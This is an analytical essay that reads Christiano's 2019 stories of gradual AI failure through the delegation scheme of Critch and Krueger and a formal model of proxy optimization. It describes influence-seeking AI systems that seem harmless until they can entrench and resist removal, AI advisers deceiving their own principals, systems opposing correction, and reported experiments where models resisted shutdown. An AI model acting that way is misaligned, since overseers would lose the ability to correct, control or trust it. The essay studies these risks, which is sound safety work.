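# The 2019 stories of gradual AI failure, read as many humans delegating to many AI systems

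## The 2019 stories and the four kinds of delegation

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes two ways humanity could lose control of its future to AI without any one machine seizing it. He posted the essay on 17 March 2019 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where many AI safety researchers publish informally. Christiano had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and gone on to work at OpenAI on alignment, which is roughly the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend. In Part I, society increasingly pursues goals that are easy to measure, and human intentions have less and less influence. In Part II, AI systems that seek influence entrench themselves, and one day people find they cannot get rid of them.

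Fifteen months later, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, proposed sorting relations between humans and AI systems by whether one or many humans delegate to one or many AI systems. Under that scheme, the 2019 stories look like cases of many humans delegating to many AI systems. It is less obvious whether the number of humans and AI systems explains anything about the failures or only describes the setting.

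### The two stories

Christiano thought failure would probably not look like what he called the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious AI system takes its makers by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. His own stories assume that people are already using AI fairly widely across the world. If AI improves fast enough, that may never happen, and he conceded that his expectations would then move back toward the stereotype. He thought the basic problems would be much the same in that case, but would play out inside one AI laboratory.

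Part I distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for actions that lead to the vote. Neither method is much use to a friend who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, since no quick measurement separates good help from bad. Christiano also contrasted reducing reported crimes with reducing actual crime, and raising reported life satisfaction with helping people live good lives. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal because, as Christiano put it to a commenter, it largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. People will try to use this power through proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about.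 Under enough pressure, improving the proxy no longer improves the real thing, as when a police force lowers its complaint figures by suppressing complaints.

For a while people notice when the proxies fail and repair them. Eventually the repairs also become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them to the same process of trial and error, aimed at another measurable target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

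In the second story, training may produce AI systems that seek influence. Machine learning tries out huge numbers of policies (rules for choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. Some sufficiently capable policies may tend to preserve and extend their control over events, whatever task they were given. These policies would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so developers could not use the score to distinguish an influence-seeking system from an honest one. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He worried because many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training also proceeds by small changes to policies that already work, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to improve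 a policy's score. On balance, he found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Early on, these systems make themselves useful and look harmless, and giving more responsibility to whichever systems seem nice only rewards seeming nice. The systems stop benefiting from good behaviour once society can no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together, through a shared cause or because one failure sets off the next. Christiano expected such a failure to come during a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In this scenario, "going out with a bang", a few systems go wrong, the disturbance pushes others into conditions that their training did not cover, and those go wrong too. In his view, this differs from an ordinary accident or war because powerful influence-seeking systems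 remain afterwards and people probably cannot remove them. He also allowed for a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that nothing happens.

Some early readers misunderstood the word "influence". In a Vox article, Dylan Matthews took it to mean social influence, the skill of getting people to do things. Christiano agreed in the comments that this was a mistake and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant.

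### The condition: intent alignment unsolved

Christiano offered both stories as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", not as a forecast. He wrote under the post that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

He had defined the term in another essay, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." A human assistant who tries their best to help an employer but misjudges what the employer needs is still aligned, and so is an AI system in the same position. The definition leaves out the separate problem of working out the right thing to do. A system is misaligned only if it is trying to do something else. In Part I it pursues a proxy, and in Part II it seeks influence. Christiano thought there was no clean line between a system whose proxy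 has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy at all.

This condition excludes a good deal from the stories. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, answered the post with five further scenarios. In one, AI-powered propaganda drives everyone effectively insane. In another, groups of humans leave to colonise the universe and build utopias that turn out to be terrible. Christiano replied that he was only trying to clarify what happens if intent alignment fails. He treated two of Dai's scenarios as factors that would make his own stories worse and the other three as different problems. Dai was not sure this division was right, since the propaganda case looked to him like an extreme form of Part I.

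The definition also has only one A and one H. By that definition, a relation between a single system and a single operator has gone wrong in both stories, yet the stories involve many institutions and machines. Much of the difficulty in classifying them by the number of humans and AI systems comes from this mismatch.

### In what sense the failure is gradual

Only Part I of the 2019 post describes a failure that is gradual throughout, though people often cite the whole post as the gradual alternative to a sudden AI takeover. Christiano introduced Part I as a possible "slow-rolling catastrophe". In Part II, influence-seeking systems accumulate power over a long period of apparently normal life, and then the world goes through what he called a rapid phase transition to a state where humans have lost control altogether.

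Even Part I may not last long. The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the post gave readers a false idea of the end state, because it could leave them thinking that AI systems never take control by force. Christiano acknowledged the miscommunication. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an enormous acceleration of technology, so the Part I period "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. If people in 2050 are looking at a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure that captures a star's whole output), he wrote, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened during 2048 and 2049. Asked how long it would take to get from things going badly wrong to an outright takeover, he guessed on the order of a year. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it included people's last chance to change the outcome.

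Shulman doubted that the middle stage was stable. If people have fairly well aligned AI, he argued, they will use it at once to build better aligned AI and to undo the damage. If they have already lost the power to undo it, they will go on to lose nearly all control. On that view, Part I hardly happens. Another commenter, SoerenMind, reasonably replied that systems that are only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong thing when people use them to work on alignment, and humans would then have to check solutions they may not understand.

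Christiano still held the gradual picture in 2021, with a similar timeline. He told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that by default he imagined the world would "gradually drift off the rails", with humans understanding less and less of what was going on. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and can never find out why nothing comes of them. In the same interview he put the time between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete at one to five years. So "gradual" here means that humans don't lose control on any single day, not that the loss takes decades.

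### Delegation by number

Critch and Krueger wrote for researchers who want to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and they organised their survey of twenty-nine research directions around delegation. In their sense, people delegate when they want something done and make one or more AI systems responsible for it. The same relation could be described as AI systems assisting people, but Critch and Krueger chose delegation so that their argument would not depend on AI systems having a point of view.

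They did not build on "alignment" either, because its meaning is at least somewhat clear for one system and one person, but much less clear when several people want different things. Nor is it clear whether a group of systems is aligned when each one serves its own user, or only when their combined behaviour is acceptable. Delegation makes sense with any number of humans and systems. There are four kinds, depending on whether there is one or more than one of each, and the humans are always named first.

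- **Single/single:** one human delegates to one AI system. A driver asks a navigation app for a route. Critch and Krueger compare this kind to a chief executive, Alice, who gives work to an employee, Bob. She has to understand what Bob can do, explain what she wants, and be able to revoke his access to the building if he starts behaving erratically. They call these three abilities comprehension, instruction and control.
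- **Single/multi:** one human delegates to several AI systems. A retailer uses one system to set prices, another to order stock and a third to route its vans. New trouble can come from the combination. Each system may have a safe procedure for shutting down, and yet shutting all of them down at once may be dangerous.
- **Multi/single:** several humans delegate to one AI system. The households in a block of flats share an automated heating controller, disagree about the right temperature, and can have only one. Critch and Krueger's usual case is a committee that oversees a powerful system.
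- **Multi/multi:** several humans delegate to several AI systems. When two self-driving cars meet, there are at least four parties, two cars and two passengers, and each car has to protect its own passenger while respecting the other vehicle. With thousands of cars, a traffic jam can form that no passenger asked for.

A "human" in this scheme can also be a company or another institution, if it is organised tightly enough to act as one. Critch said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* that he began using the terms in 2018, in a course he taught at Berkeley, because students kept switching between scenarios without noticing.

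Critch's own example in that conversation shows how one kind of delegation can turn into another. A company, say Microsoft, receives 10,000 customer emails in a day and pays OpenAI to have a language model summarise what the customers want. The customers are responsible for what they ask, Microsoft for what it provides, and OpenAI for whether the summary is accurate. If the summaries are wrong, customers complain to Microsoft, and Microsoft complains to OpenAI. No one is solely responsible for the result, even though the arrangement looks like one firm using one system. When other firms buy the same service, the case becomes multi/multi without anyone having planned it.

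### Why the many-to-many reading is an interpretation

The 2019 post has plenty of material for a multi/multi reading. Christiano described corporations, investors, law enforcement and legislatures that all rely on AI or on institutions that AI has transformed, and attempts at reform that run into "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". His later talk with Filan fits the vocabulary of delegation even better. Filan asked why people could not simply take back the work they had handed over. Christiano answered that nothing else would do the work as efficiently, so opting out might be a very hard coordination problem. He added that if there were, say, 10 billion humans and 100 billion human-level AI systems, the systems together could stop the humans from taking the work back.

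But Christiano did not sort his cases by the number of humans or AI systems involved. He wrote that the worry about influence-seeking exists whether the reasoning happens within a single computer or across an economy of interacting agents, and his remark about the AI laboratory suggests the same. A later commenter, Zack Davis, summed up Part II as the classic "treacherous turn" (a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so) happening piecemeal across many systems in society rather than in one. Reading Part II by number in this way is natural, but it leaves open whether the spread across many systems is part of what goes wrong or only the form the failure takes.

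Critch and Krueger used the four kinds of delegation to sort research, not catastrophes. They classified deployments of AI technology that humanity could not survive according to whether one team of developers was mainly responsible, whether that team recognised how powerful and how misaligned its technology was, and whether it released the technology voluntarily. Calling the 2019 stories multi/multi therefore applies a classification of research problems to two scenarios whose author was not counting the humans or AI systems involved.

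That can still be worth doing if the questions are taken in order. The first is what to count as one human and as one AI system, since a police force has thousands of officers and a single trained model may run in a million copies. The second is how many humans and AI systems each story contains under that rule. The third is whether the numbers matter, in the sense that the failure would disappear if there were only one human or only one AI system, and if they don't, what is causing it. The fourth is how much of the later classification was already present in 2019, and the fifth is which failures fit neither the two stories nor any of the four kinds.

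## How to count the humans and the AI systems in a story

A count of humans and AI systems must start from acts of delegation, because a story usually mentions many people and machines that are not involved in a given delegation. The procedure has five steps.

1. List every point at which someone makes an AI system responsible for a task.
2. For each one, name the principal, the delegate, and the people who feel the result but delegated nothing.
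3. Choose a rule for what makes one human and one AI system.
4. Count.
5. Count again under another rule and see whether the label changes. If it does, the label depends on the rule as well as on the story.

In Critch's example of the customer emails, the only entry on the list is Microsoft giving OpenAI's model the job of summarizing them. Microsoft is the principal and the model is the delegate. The result affects the customers, but they delegated nothing to the model and may not know it exists. If the model passed some of the emails to a second model, that handover would go on the list too, with Microsoft still as the principal.

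Finding the principal doesn't settle how many delegates there are. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls tying an AI system's action to a human principal "thin" identification, and telling one AI agent from another "thick" identification. In its opening story, set in 2030, a user accepts an assistant's offer to speed up the home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Even if the logs traced every step to the user's "yes", they wouldn't show whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

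### Critch and Krueger's rules

Critch and Krueger count an institution as one human if an AI system could model it as a single person. They leave the question of when that holds to future research. The count can also change over time, even if nobody joins or leaves the institution. Critch and Krueger point out that the creators of a powerful system may act as one party while they build it, then disagree about how to use it once they see what it can do. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Critch said that any institution large enough to win a race to develop AI would probably have dissident members.

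Critch and Krueger define an AI system much more loosely, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. A chess program qualifies, and so does a whole society of machines. This lets them avoid arguing about what an agent is, but it doesn't determine how many AI systems a story contains, since any group of AI systems is also an AI system. Critch said in the same interview that one can think of all the self-driving cars in the world as one big system, though it takes a deliberate effort. A traffic jam of self-driving cars can therefore be multi/multi or multi/single, depending on whether one counts the cars separately or as one system.

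To count AI systems, Critch and Krueger use a stricter definition, which they give at the start of their chapter on single/multi delegation. "Multiple AI systems" means units with *operational separation*. Each unit runs on its own physical or virtual hardware, and information flows freely among its own sensors, processors and actuators (the parts that act on the world), while comparatively little passes between units. Critch and Krueger avoid treating the whole collection as a single agent, though they see the temptation, because doing so hides the difficulty of deciding how much independence each unit should have and how to divide the work.

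Even so, they sometimes count several units as one. For example, they describe AI systems whose war leaves the planet uninhabitable as one aggregate system that humanity cannot survive. This is consistent with their early statement that both views may be useful. Explaining why the war began requires looking at each side separately, but only their combined effect matters for whether humans survive.

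Operational separation is also a matter of degree. Two programs are clearly separate if they exchange a short message every hour and clearly not if they share all their memory, but Critch and Krueger give no threshold for the cases in between.

### By model, by product or by copy

Few stories about AI failure describe how much data passes between machines, so a reader usually needs a rule that requires less information. There are three obvious candidates.

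One way to count the AI systems is to count underlying models, the trained networks on which products run, because a fault from training can appear in every product that uses the model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented thirty prominent AI agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Counting by model family instead of by product therefore reduces the total from thirty to little more than three. Staufer and colleagues warn that this dependence creates potential single points of failure, since an outage, a price change or a decline in safety at one developer can affect many products at once.

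Models and products do not correspond one to one, though. Nine of the thirty agents let the customer choose among models from different providers. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that even one conversation can involve several models, when a service switches between a standard model and one that reasons at greater length.

Another rule is to count each product with its own objective as one system. Two products can run on the same model and work against each other, as when one helps landlords raise rents and another helps tenants lower them. A thought experiment by Arbel and colleagues supports counting by objective. Anna and Betty are identical twins, and whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as *either* of them gets what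 she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and the law has to treat them as one.

Arbel and colleagues want a count that the law can use to decide whom to punish, but their argument also applies to delegation, where it also matters whether the delegates share an objective. It is hard to find out what that objective is. Two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Staufer and colleagues observe that with business software, the vendor and the customer each supply part of the agent, and neither fully sees the other's part. The influence-seeking systems in Part II of the 2019 post are dangerous because their real objective differs from their stated one.

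The remaining rule, counting running copies, comes closest to counting the systems that operate separately. Each copy has its own inputs and its own record of the task, and someone may have to shut it down individually. Copies can also get in one another's way, for instance by sending forty vans down the same road. But the count can change even when no human has decided anything new. In the story about the home internet, it rises from one to eighteen when the assistant duplicates itself.

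It isn't obvious what one copy is, so here it means one run of an AI system with its own task and its own memory. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. When a conversation switches models, *Where is the Mind?* instead counts a new individual for each model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports research that distinguishes six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, among them the weights (the numbers that training produces), the single instance, the character, and the model together with the tools around it. These philosophers want to know where something like a mind begins and ends, but we can count delegates without settling that.

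Whether copies of a model share a goal is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is limited. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown, and resisted more when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models give weight to the survival of their copies. But the models may have resisted more only because the extra sentence made shutdown sound more serious.

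### By person or by institution

Humans are easier to count than AI systems, since there are only two sensible rules. One is to count institutions, which suits stories about competition because firms and states sign the contracts, pay for the systems and fall behind if they stop using them. It also suits any case where one office can take the task back from the AI system on everyone's behalf.

Counting by person is better when members of an institution want different things from the same system. If two police commanders each tell a patrol-planning system to favour their own district, the system has two principals, whatever the contract says. Critch and Krueger's test supports this count, since nobody could model the commanders as a single person with consistent wishes.

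### An invented town

In an invented town, a supermarket uses one AI product to set prices, a bus company uses another to plan timetables, a letting agency uses a third to set rents, and the police force uses a fourth to plan patrols. The pricing and timetable products run on model A, and the rent and patrol products run on model B. Each product has ten copies running, for a total of forty. Thirty-two people give the products instructions: five at the supermarket, three at the bus company, four at the letting agency and twenty police officers.

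The list has four acts of delegation, and in each one an institution delegates to a single product. Shoppers, passengers, tenants and residents feel the results but have delegated nothing. There are four humans if each institution counts as one, and thirty-two if each person does. There are two AI systems if we count models, four if we count products and forty if we count copies. The town is multi/multi under every combination of these counting rules.

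Now suppose all four institutions switch to one product from one vendor. The product runs on a single model, and the vendor gives it a single objective, to minimize total cost across all its customers. There are still forty copies. In the table, each institution counts as one human, and the last column covers only the police force before the switch.

| AI systems counted by | Town with four products | Town with one product | Police force alone |
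|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2: multi/multi | 1: multi/single | 1: single/single |
| Product | 4: multi/multi | 1: multi/single | 1: single/single |
| Running copy | 40: multi/multi | 40: multi/multi | 10: single/multi |

After the switch, the town is multi/single if we count models or products, but still multi/multi if we count copies. Critch and Krueger would probably keep it at multi/multi. They count systems by how the copies connect, so forty separate copies with few links between them are forty systems. They also list duplicating a system and selling the copies as one way a single system becomes many. But if the vendor has all forty copies working from one constantly updated record of the whole town, the links may be rich enough to make them a single system, even though the sales contract would look the same.

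The count by product is just as sensitive to details, because it depends on how the objective is worded. If the vendor had asked for the lowest cost *for the customer*, money saved by the police would not count toward the objective of the supermarket's copies. The same instruction would then produce four objectives, and the town would again count as multi/multi.

The police force alone is the hardest case to label. If we count humans by institution, it is single/single or single/multi, as the table shows. If we count the twenty officers separately, it is multi/single when we count AI systems by model or product, and multi/multi when we count them by copy. One force with one piece of software can therefore get any of the four labels, which is a good reason to always state the counting rule with the label.

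The suspected failure should determine how to count the AI systems. The number of models is useful for studying a defect introduced in training, the number of objectives for products that pursue conflicting ones, and the number of copies for congestion or a difficult shutdown.

### Common errors

It is easy to count owners by mistake when counting AI systems. Someone who writes "multi" for the AI systems because the town still has four customers after the switch has counted the humans again instead of the systems. Writing "single" because there is one vendor is the opposite mistake, since one vendor could have sold the town all four of the original products, which had four objectives and two models among them.

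People also tend to treat copies of one model as independent. Suppose a copy of the patrol planner misreads a certain kind of burglary report one time in twenty. If the errors of ten copies were independent, all ten would misread the same report about once in ten trillion times. But if the fault lies in the model, and all ten copies get the same report with the same instructions, they may all misread it together one time in twenty. Their agreement is then little better evidence than one copy's reading. Copies can still act differently if they have different instructions or memories. Separate models may share errors too, but showing that they do takes separate evidence.

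The last common error is to count the people harmed as principals. If the letting agency's product sets the rents of 5,000 tenants, only the agency has delegated to AI. The tenants belong on the list as people affected, even though the four kinds of delegation don't include them.

A person's role can change from one act to the next, however. A tenant who asks the agency's chatbot to book a boiler repair is a principal for that task, but is only affected when the rent goes up. Residents who vote for the officials in charge of the police also delegate, but to other humans. Delegation to an AI system begins only when the police force has one plan its patrols.

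## Erosion of control through measurable goals: who delegates to whom

Part I of *What failure looks like* gives corporations, investors, law enforcement and legislatures as examples of institutions whose proxies eventually fail. Counting the humans and AI systems in these examples takes some interpretation, because Christiano described what each institution would end up doing but seldom mentioned who had told which AI system to do it. This report counts each institution as one human and each AI product with its own objective as one system, and assumes that AI systems do the work that goes wrong.

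### Four institutions and the people they harm

Corporations deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit. The corporation delegates to AI systems that set prices, write advertising and deal with regulators. Christiano expected that pursuing profit would eventually mean mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Most of the harm falls on consumers, who have delegated nothing. The corporation may be getting exactly what it asked for, because profit is the goal for many of its shareholders. Profit is a proxy for consumer value only to a society that tolerates corporations because they are useful.

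The investors in Part I own shares in increasingly profitable corporations, and some try to use the profits to change the world. They end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. If the adviser is an AI system, the investor is the principal, the proxy is the investor's belief that the money has had an effect, and the system deceives its own principal. The people the investor meant to help also lose out, but as outsiders to the delegation.

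A police force tries to reduce complaints and raise citizens' reported sense of security. Eventually it hides its failures, suppresses complaints and coerces citizens, who are again not party to the delegation. The force is also a victim of its own system if its leaders want safe streets and get doctored figures, but not if good figures are all they want, since the system then does what they want.

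Legislators want laws that seem to address real problems and help constituents. In Christiano's version, this ends with legislation that undermines people's ability to perceive problems, along with increasingly convincing stories about where the world is going. The constituents are the legislators' principals, but they have not delegated anything to an AI system. The harm to them also makes the other three harms worse, because people who can't perceive problems won't notice that the police figures are false.

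| Example | Principal | Delegate | Proxy | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations and consumers | Corporation | Pricing, sales and lobbying systems | Profit | Mainly outsiders |
| Investors and advisers | Investor | Advisory system | Investor's belief in having had an impact | The principal |
| Police and citizens | Police force | Systems that plan and report police work | Complaints, reported security | Outsiders, and perhaps the principal |
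| Legislators and constituents | Legislature | Systems that draft and promote laws | Appearance of solving problems | Mainly outsiders |

Each example alone could be single/single, with one institution delegating to one system and many people affected by the result. Part I becomes multi/multi once all these institutions exist in the same world. But much of the impression that it involves many humans comes from the consumers, citizens and constituents, who aren't principals.

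The corporate example also fits awkwardly with Christiano's condition that intent alignment is unsolved, because a system that raises profits for a firm that wants profits is aligned with that firm. Sam Clarke tried to fill in the details of Part I in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020). In a footnote, he worried that the story could happen even if intent alignment were satisfactorily solved, but he left that possibility for another time.

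The police example doesn't require AI either. Clarke discusses CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which influences officers' promotion and pay. By his account, it made cities much safer at first. Later, officers misreported crimes to lower the crime figures, and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to raise the activity figures. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Clarke's source is a podcast, so these numbers are uncertain. If they are roughly right, the proxy did a lot of good before it became misleading.

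### How a proxy first helps and then harms

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this pattern. The model has one human and one robot, standing for any designer and any AI agent.

The state of the world is a list of *L* attributes that the human cares about, such as safety, privacy and low taxes. The human's true utility is a continuous function that rises whenever any attribute rises. But the human can mention only *J* of the attributes to the robot, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot receives a proxy utility function that depends only on those *J* attributes and rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising, and each has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step, through feasible states only, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as possible.

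If this process settles at a final state, every attribute that the human left out is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the human did mention, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that the final state may not be bad.

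Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy is bad without limit. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, take any incomplete proxy, any attribute it doesn't mention and any level of utility, however low. If that attribute's floor is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the human at or below that level of utility. The converse also holds, so the condition is necessary and sufficient. The result does not depend on which optimization algorithm the robot uses.

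Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses, with the gain shrinking toward zero. The proof also assumes that utility and resource use are each sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and that the resources needed for one more unit never fall below some positive minimum.

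In an invented example, a police force cares about freedom from complaints (*m*), which it measures, and actual safety (*u*), which it doesn't. Its utility is √*m* + √*u*. Neither quantity can fall below zero, and their sum can't exceed 10. The force tells its AI system to raise *m*.

| Stage | *m* | *u* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Spare resources used up | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
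| One unit taken from safety | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At the start, six units of resources are idle, and the system can raise *m* without touching *u*. Once they run out, each further unit of *m* comes out of *u*. At (8, 2), a little more safety is worth twice as much as the same amount of freedom from complaints, so the trade lowers utility, and further trades lower it faster. Anyone who watches only *m* sees uninterrupted progress. The best feasible state is (5, 5), with a utility of 4.47, and the system never passes through it. Even the early rise in utility takes some luck, because the objective gives the system no reason to leave *u* alone while there are spare resources.

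The force still ends up better off than it began, with a utility of 3.16 compared with 2.83. So the case illustrates the result about floors, not the theorem about unlimited harm. To illustrate the theorem, *u* has to be able to go below zero, as when the police go from neglecting citizens to extorting money from them. If each unit below zero lowers utility by one point, then with a floor of −1 the system ends at (11, −1) with a utility of 2.32, which is worse than the start. With a floor of −5, it ends at (15, −5) with a utility of −1.13.

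Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the objective. Overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

The model allows two remedies. The robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to require for a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The human can also step in at regular intervals to change the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot may behave arbitrarily badly, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. If it doesn't waste resources, the human can guarantee some improvement by always naming the attributes that matter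 most at the moment. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the human to react, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the human from adjusting the proxy.

In Part I, both conditions eventually fail, because people can't keep up with the repairs and the optimizers oppose those repairs. The model supports the order of events in the story, but it doesn't show whether real institutions will lose the ability to make repairs. The result can be used more cautiously as a reason to limit how hard a system optimizes, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) classifies it this way in a survey of earlier work. In the police case, limiting optimization would mean stopping at *m* = 8.

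### Part I with one human and one AI system

The reduction test is to cut a story down to one human or one AI system and check whether the failure still happens. The rise and fall of utility plainly does, since the model has only one human and one AI system to begin with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work. The basic mechanism of Part I is therefore single/single, which fits Christiano's remark that the same problems could occur inside one AI laboratory.

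It is less clear that one human would fail to stop. A police chief who could see both *m* and *u*, and who had no rivals, would halt the system at (8, 2) or steer it toward (5, 5). She would fail to do either if she could see only *m*, if her force could no longer function without the system, or if the system resisted her. None of these conditions requires a second human. The story in Part I can therefore end in a permanent loss of control with one human and one system, but a bad proxy alone is not enough to cause it.

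### What a rival adds

Suppose two countries, A and B, have both reached (8, 2), and each can stop there or continue to (10, 0). Assume that a country with a lower *m* than its rival falls behind and loses two points of utility to that rival. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B stops | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4.24, 4.24 | 2.24, 5.16 |
| **A pushes on** | 5.16, 2.24 | 3.16, 3.16 |

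If B stops, A gets 5.16 by pushing on and 4.24 by stopping. If B pushes on, A gets 3.16 by pushing on and 2.24 by stopping. Pushing on is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both push on and get 3.16. Each would have got 4.24 if both had stopped. Both countries know where the peak is and can see themselves going past it, but each would do worse by stopping there alone. This is a coordination failure, which a single human can't have.

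Part I describes this situation when it discusses states that slow down and rapidly fall behind. Christiano added that appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals, so a state that slows down looks worse by the measure its citizens and rivals are watching.

Adding a second human changes the outcome only if the transfer is large enough. A country that pushes on loses 1.08 points of its own utility (4.24 minus 3.16). If a country lost less than that by falling behind, each would do better to stop regardless of what the other did, and there would be no trap.

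The trap comes from having several principals who compete, not from adding a second AI system. If one government ran both countries, each with its own system, it would stop both, because stopping both gives a total of 8.49 and pushing both gives 6.32. If two rival governments rented the same AI product and each set its own target, the payoffs would be exactly as in the table. One system under the joint control of both governments could hold them both at (8, 2), but they would first have to agree on that instruction, and that agreement would already solve their problem.

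Christiano's "millions of optimizers" pose a separate problem because they actively resist reform rather than only making restraint disadvantageous. A later critic on the Alignment Forum saw no good reason why millions of systems with simple goals should push in one direction rather than mostly cancel each other out. However, systems that otherwise push in different directions can all resist a repair if it lowers all their scores. Moving from (10, 0) back to (8, 2) reduces *m*, so every system that maximizes *m* has its own reason to resist. The critic has a point when a repair moves profit from one firm to another, because the second firm's systems would favour it. One sufficiently powerful optimizer could also resist reform by itself, so this part of the story doesn't strictly depend on there being many systems either.

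### How much of Part I is about competition?

Clarke's post asked why people would not simply stop once things began to go wrong. He proposed five mechanisms that could lock the situation in:

- **Short-term incentives and collective action:** anyone who gives up AI falls behind those who keep it.
- **Regulatory capture:** people who profit from the systems block attempts to restrain them.
- **Genuine ambiguity:** the measured results look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong.
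- **Dependency and deskilling:** society can no longer run without the systems, and nobody learns the skills to replace them.
- **Opposition:** the systems themselves resist correction, by deceiving people or by more direct means.

Only the incentives to keep up need rival principals. Regulatory capture needs one party that profits and another that regulates, but they needn't be competitors. One person with one system can be unsure whether things are going well, come to depend on the system, and meet resistance from it. Clarke thought that dependency and opposition could make the loss of control permanent, while competition, capture and ambiguity explained why people would keep increasing their reliance on AI even though some of them saw the danger.

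His readers disagreed about which mechanisms matter most. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that dependency and opposition captured his own reasons for expecting lock-in, and that the other mechanisms were relevant but less important. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, saw a tragedy of the commons in which each actor gains in the short term by deploying powerful general systems, but together those systems eventually destroy everything people value. The number of humans has a great deal to do with why the failure lasts if Kosoy is right, but little if Shah is. However, Kosoy's argument concerns systems capable of long-term planning, so it seems closer to Part II.

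Shah also applied what amounts to a reduction test to one of Clarke's examples. Clarke had argued that police departments keep using racially biased prediction software because it is cheap and helps them meet their targets, and that a chief who tried to fix the bias would see reported crime rise and her career suffer. Shah asked whether someone with dictatorial power and a long view would give up the software if the alternative were biased humans, with higher crime and higher costs. He wasn't sure they would. If such a person would also keep it, the pressure on individual chiefs can't be what makes the outcome bad.

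In the colonization of New Zealand, one of Clarke's historical comparisons, competition worked alongside other causes. Each Māori tribe gained by selling land to the British for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the sales hurt the tribes collectively because the land allowed more settlers to come. In 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. A single Māori authority would not have needed guns against other tribes, but it would still have had to judge whether beneficial trade was dangerous in the long run, and it would still have faced British confiscation and war.

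Another writer on the Alignment Forum originally read Part I as mainly about competition, with competitive pressure forcing people to adopt narrow AI systems trained on easily measured targets and the combined result being a slow catastrophe. The writer doubted that the pressure would be strong enough, since the biggest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, governments can punish firms that cause serious harm, and police forces and bureaucracies hardly respond to outside pressure. Christiano replied that he had not assumed any increase in competition. He claimed that AI would make measurable goals easier to pursue relative to other goals. The writer then added a note to the post saying that this reading was apparently not what Christiano had meant in Part I, and no longer fully endorsed that section of the post.

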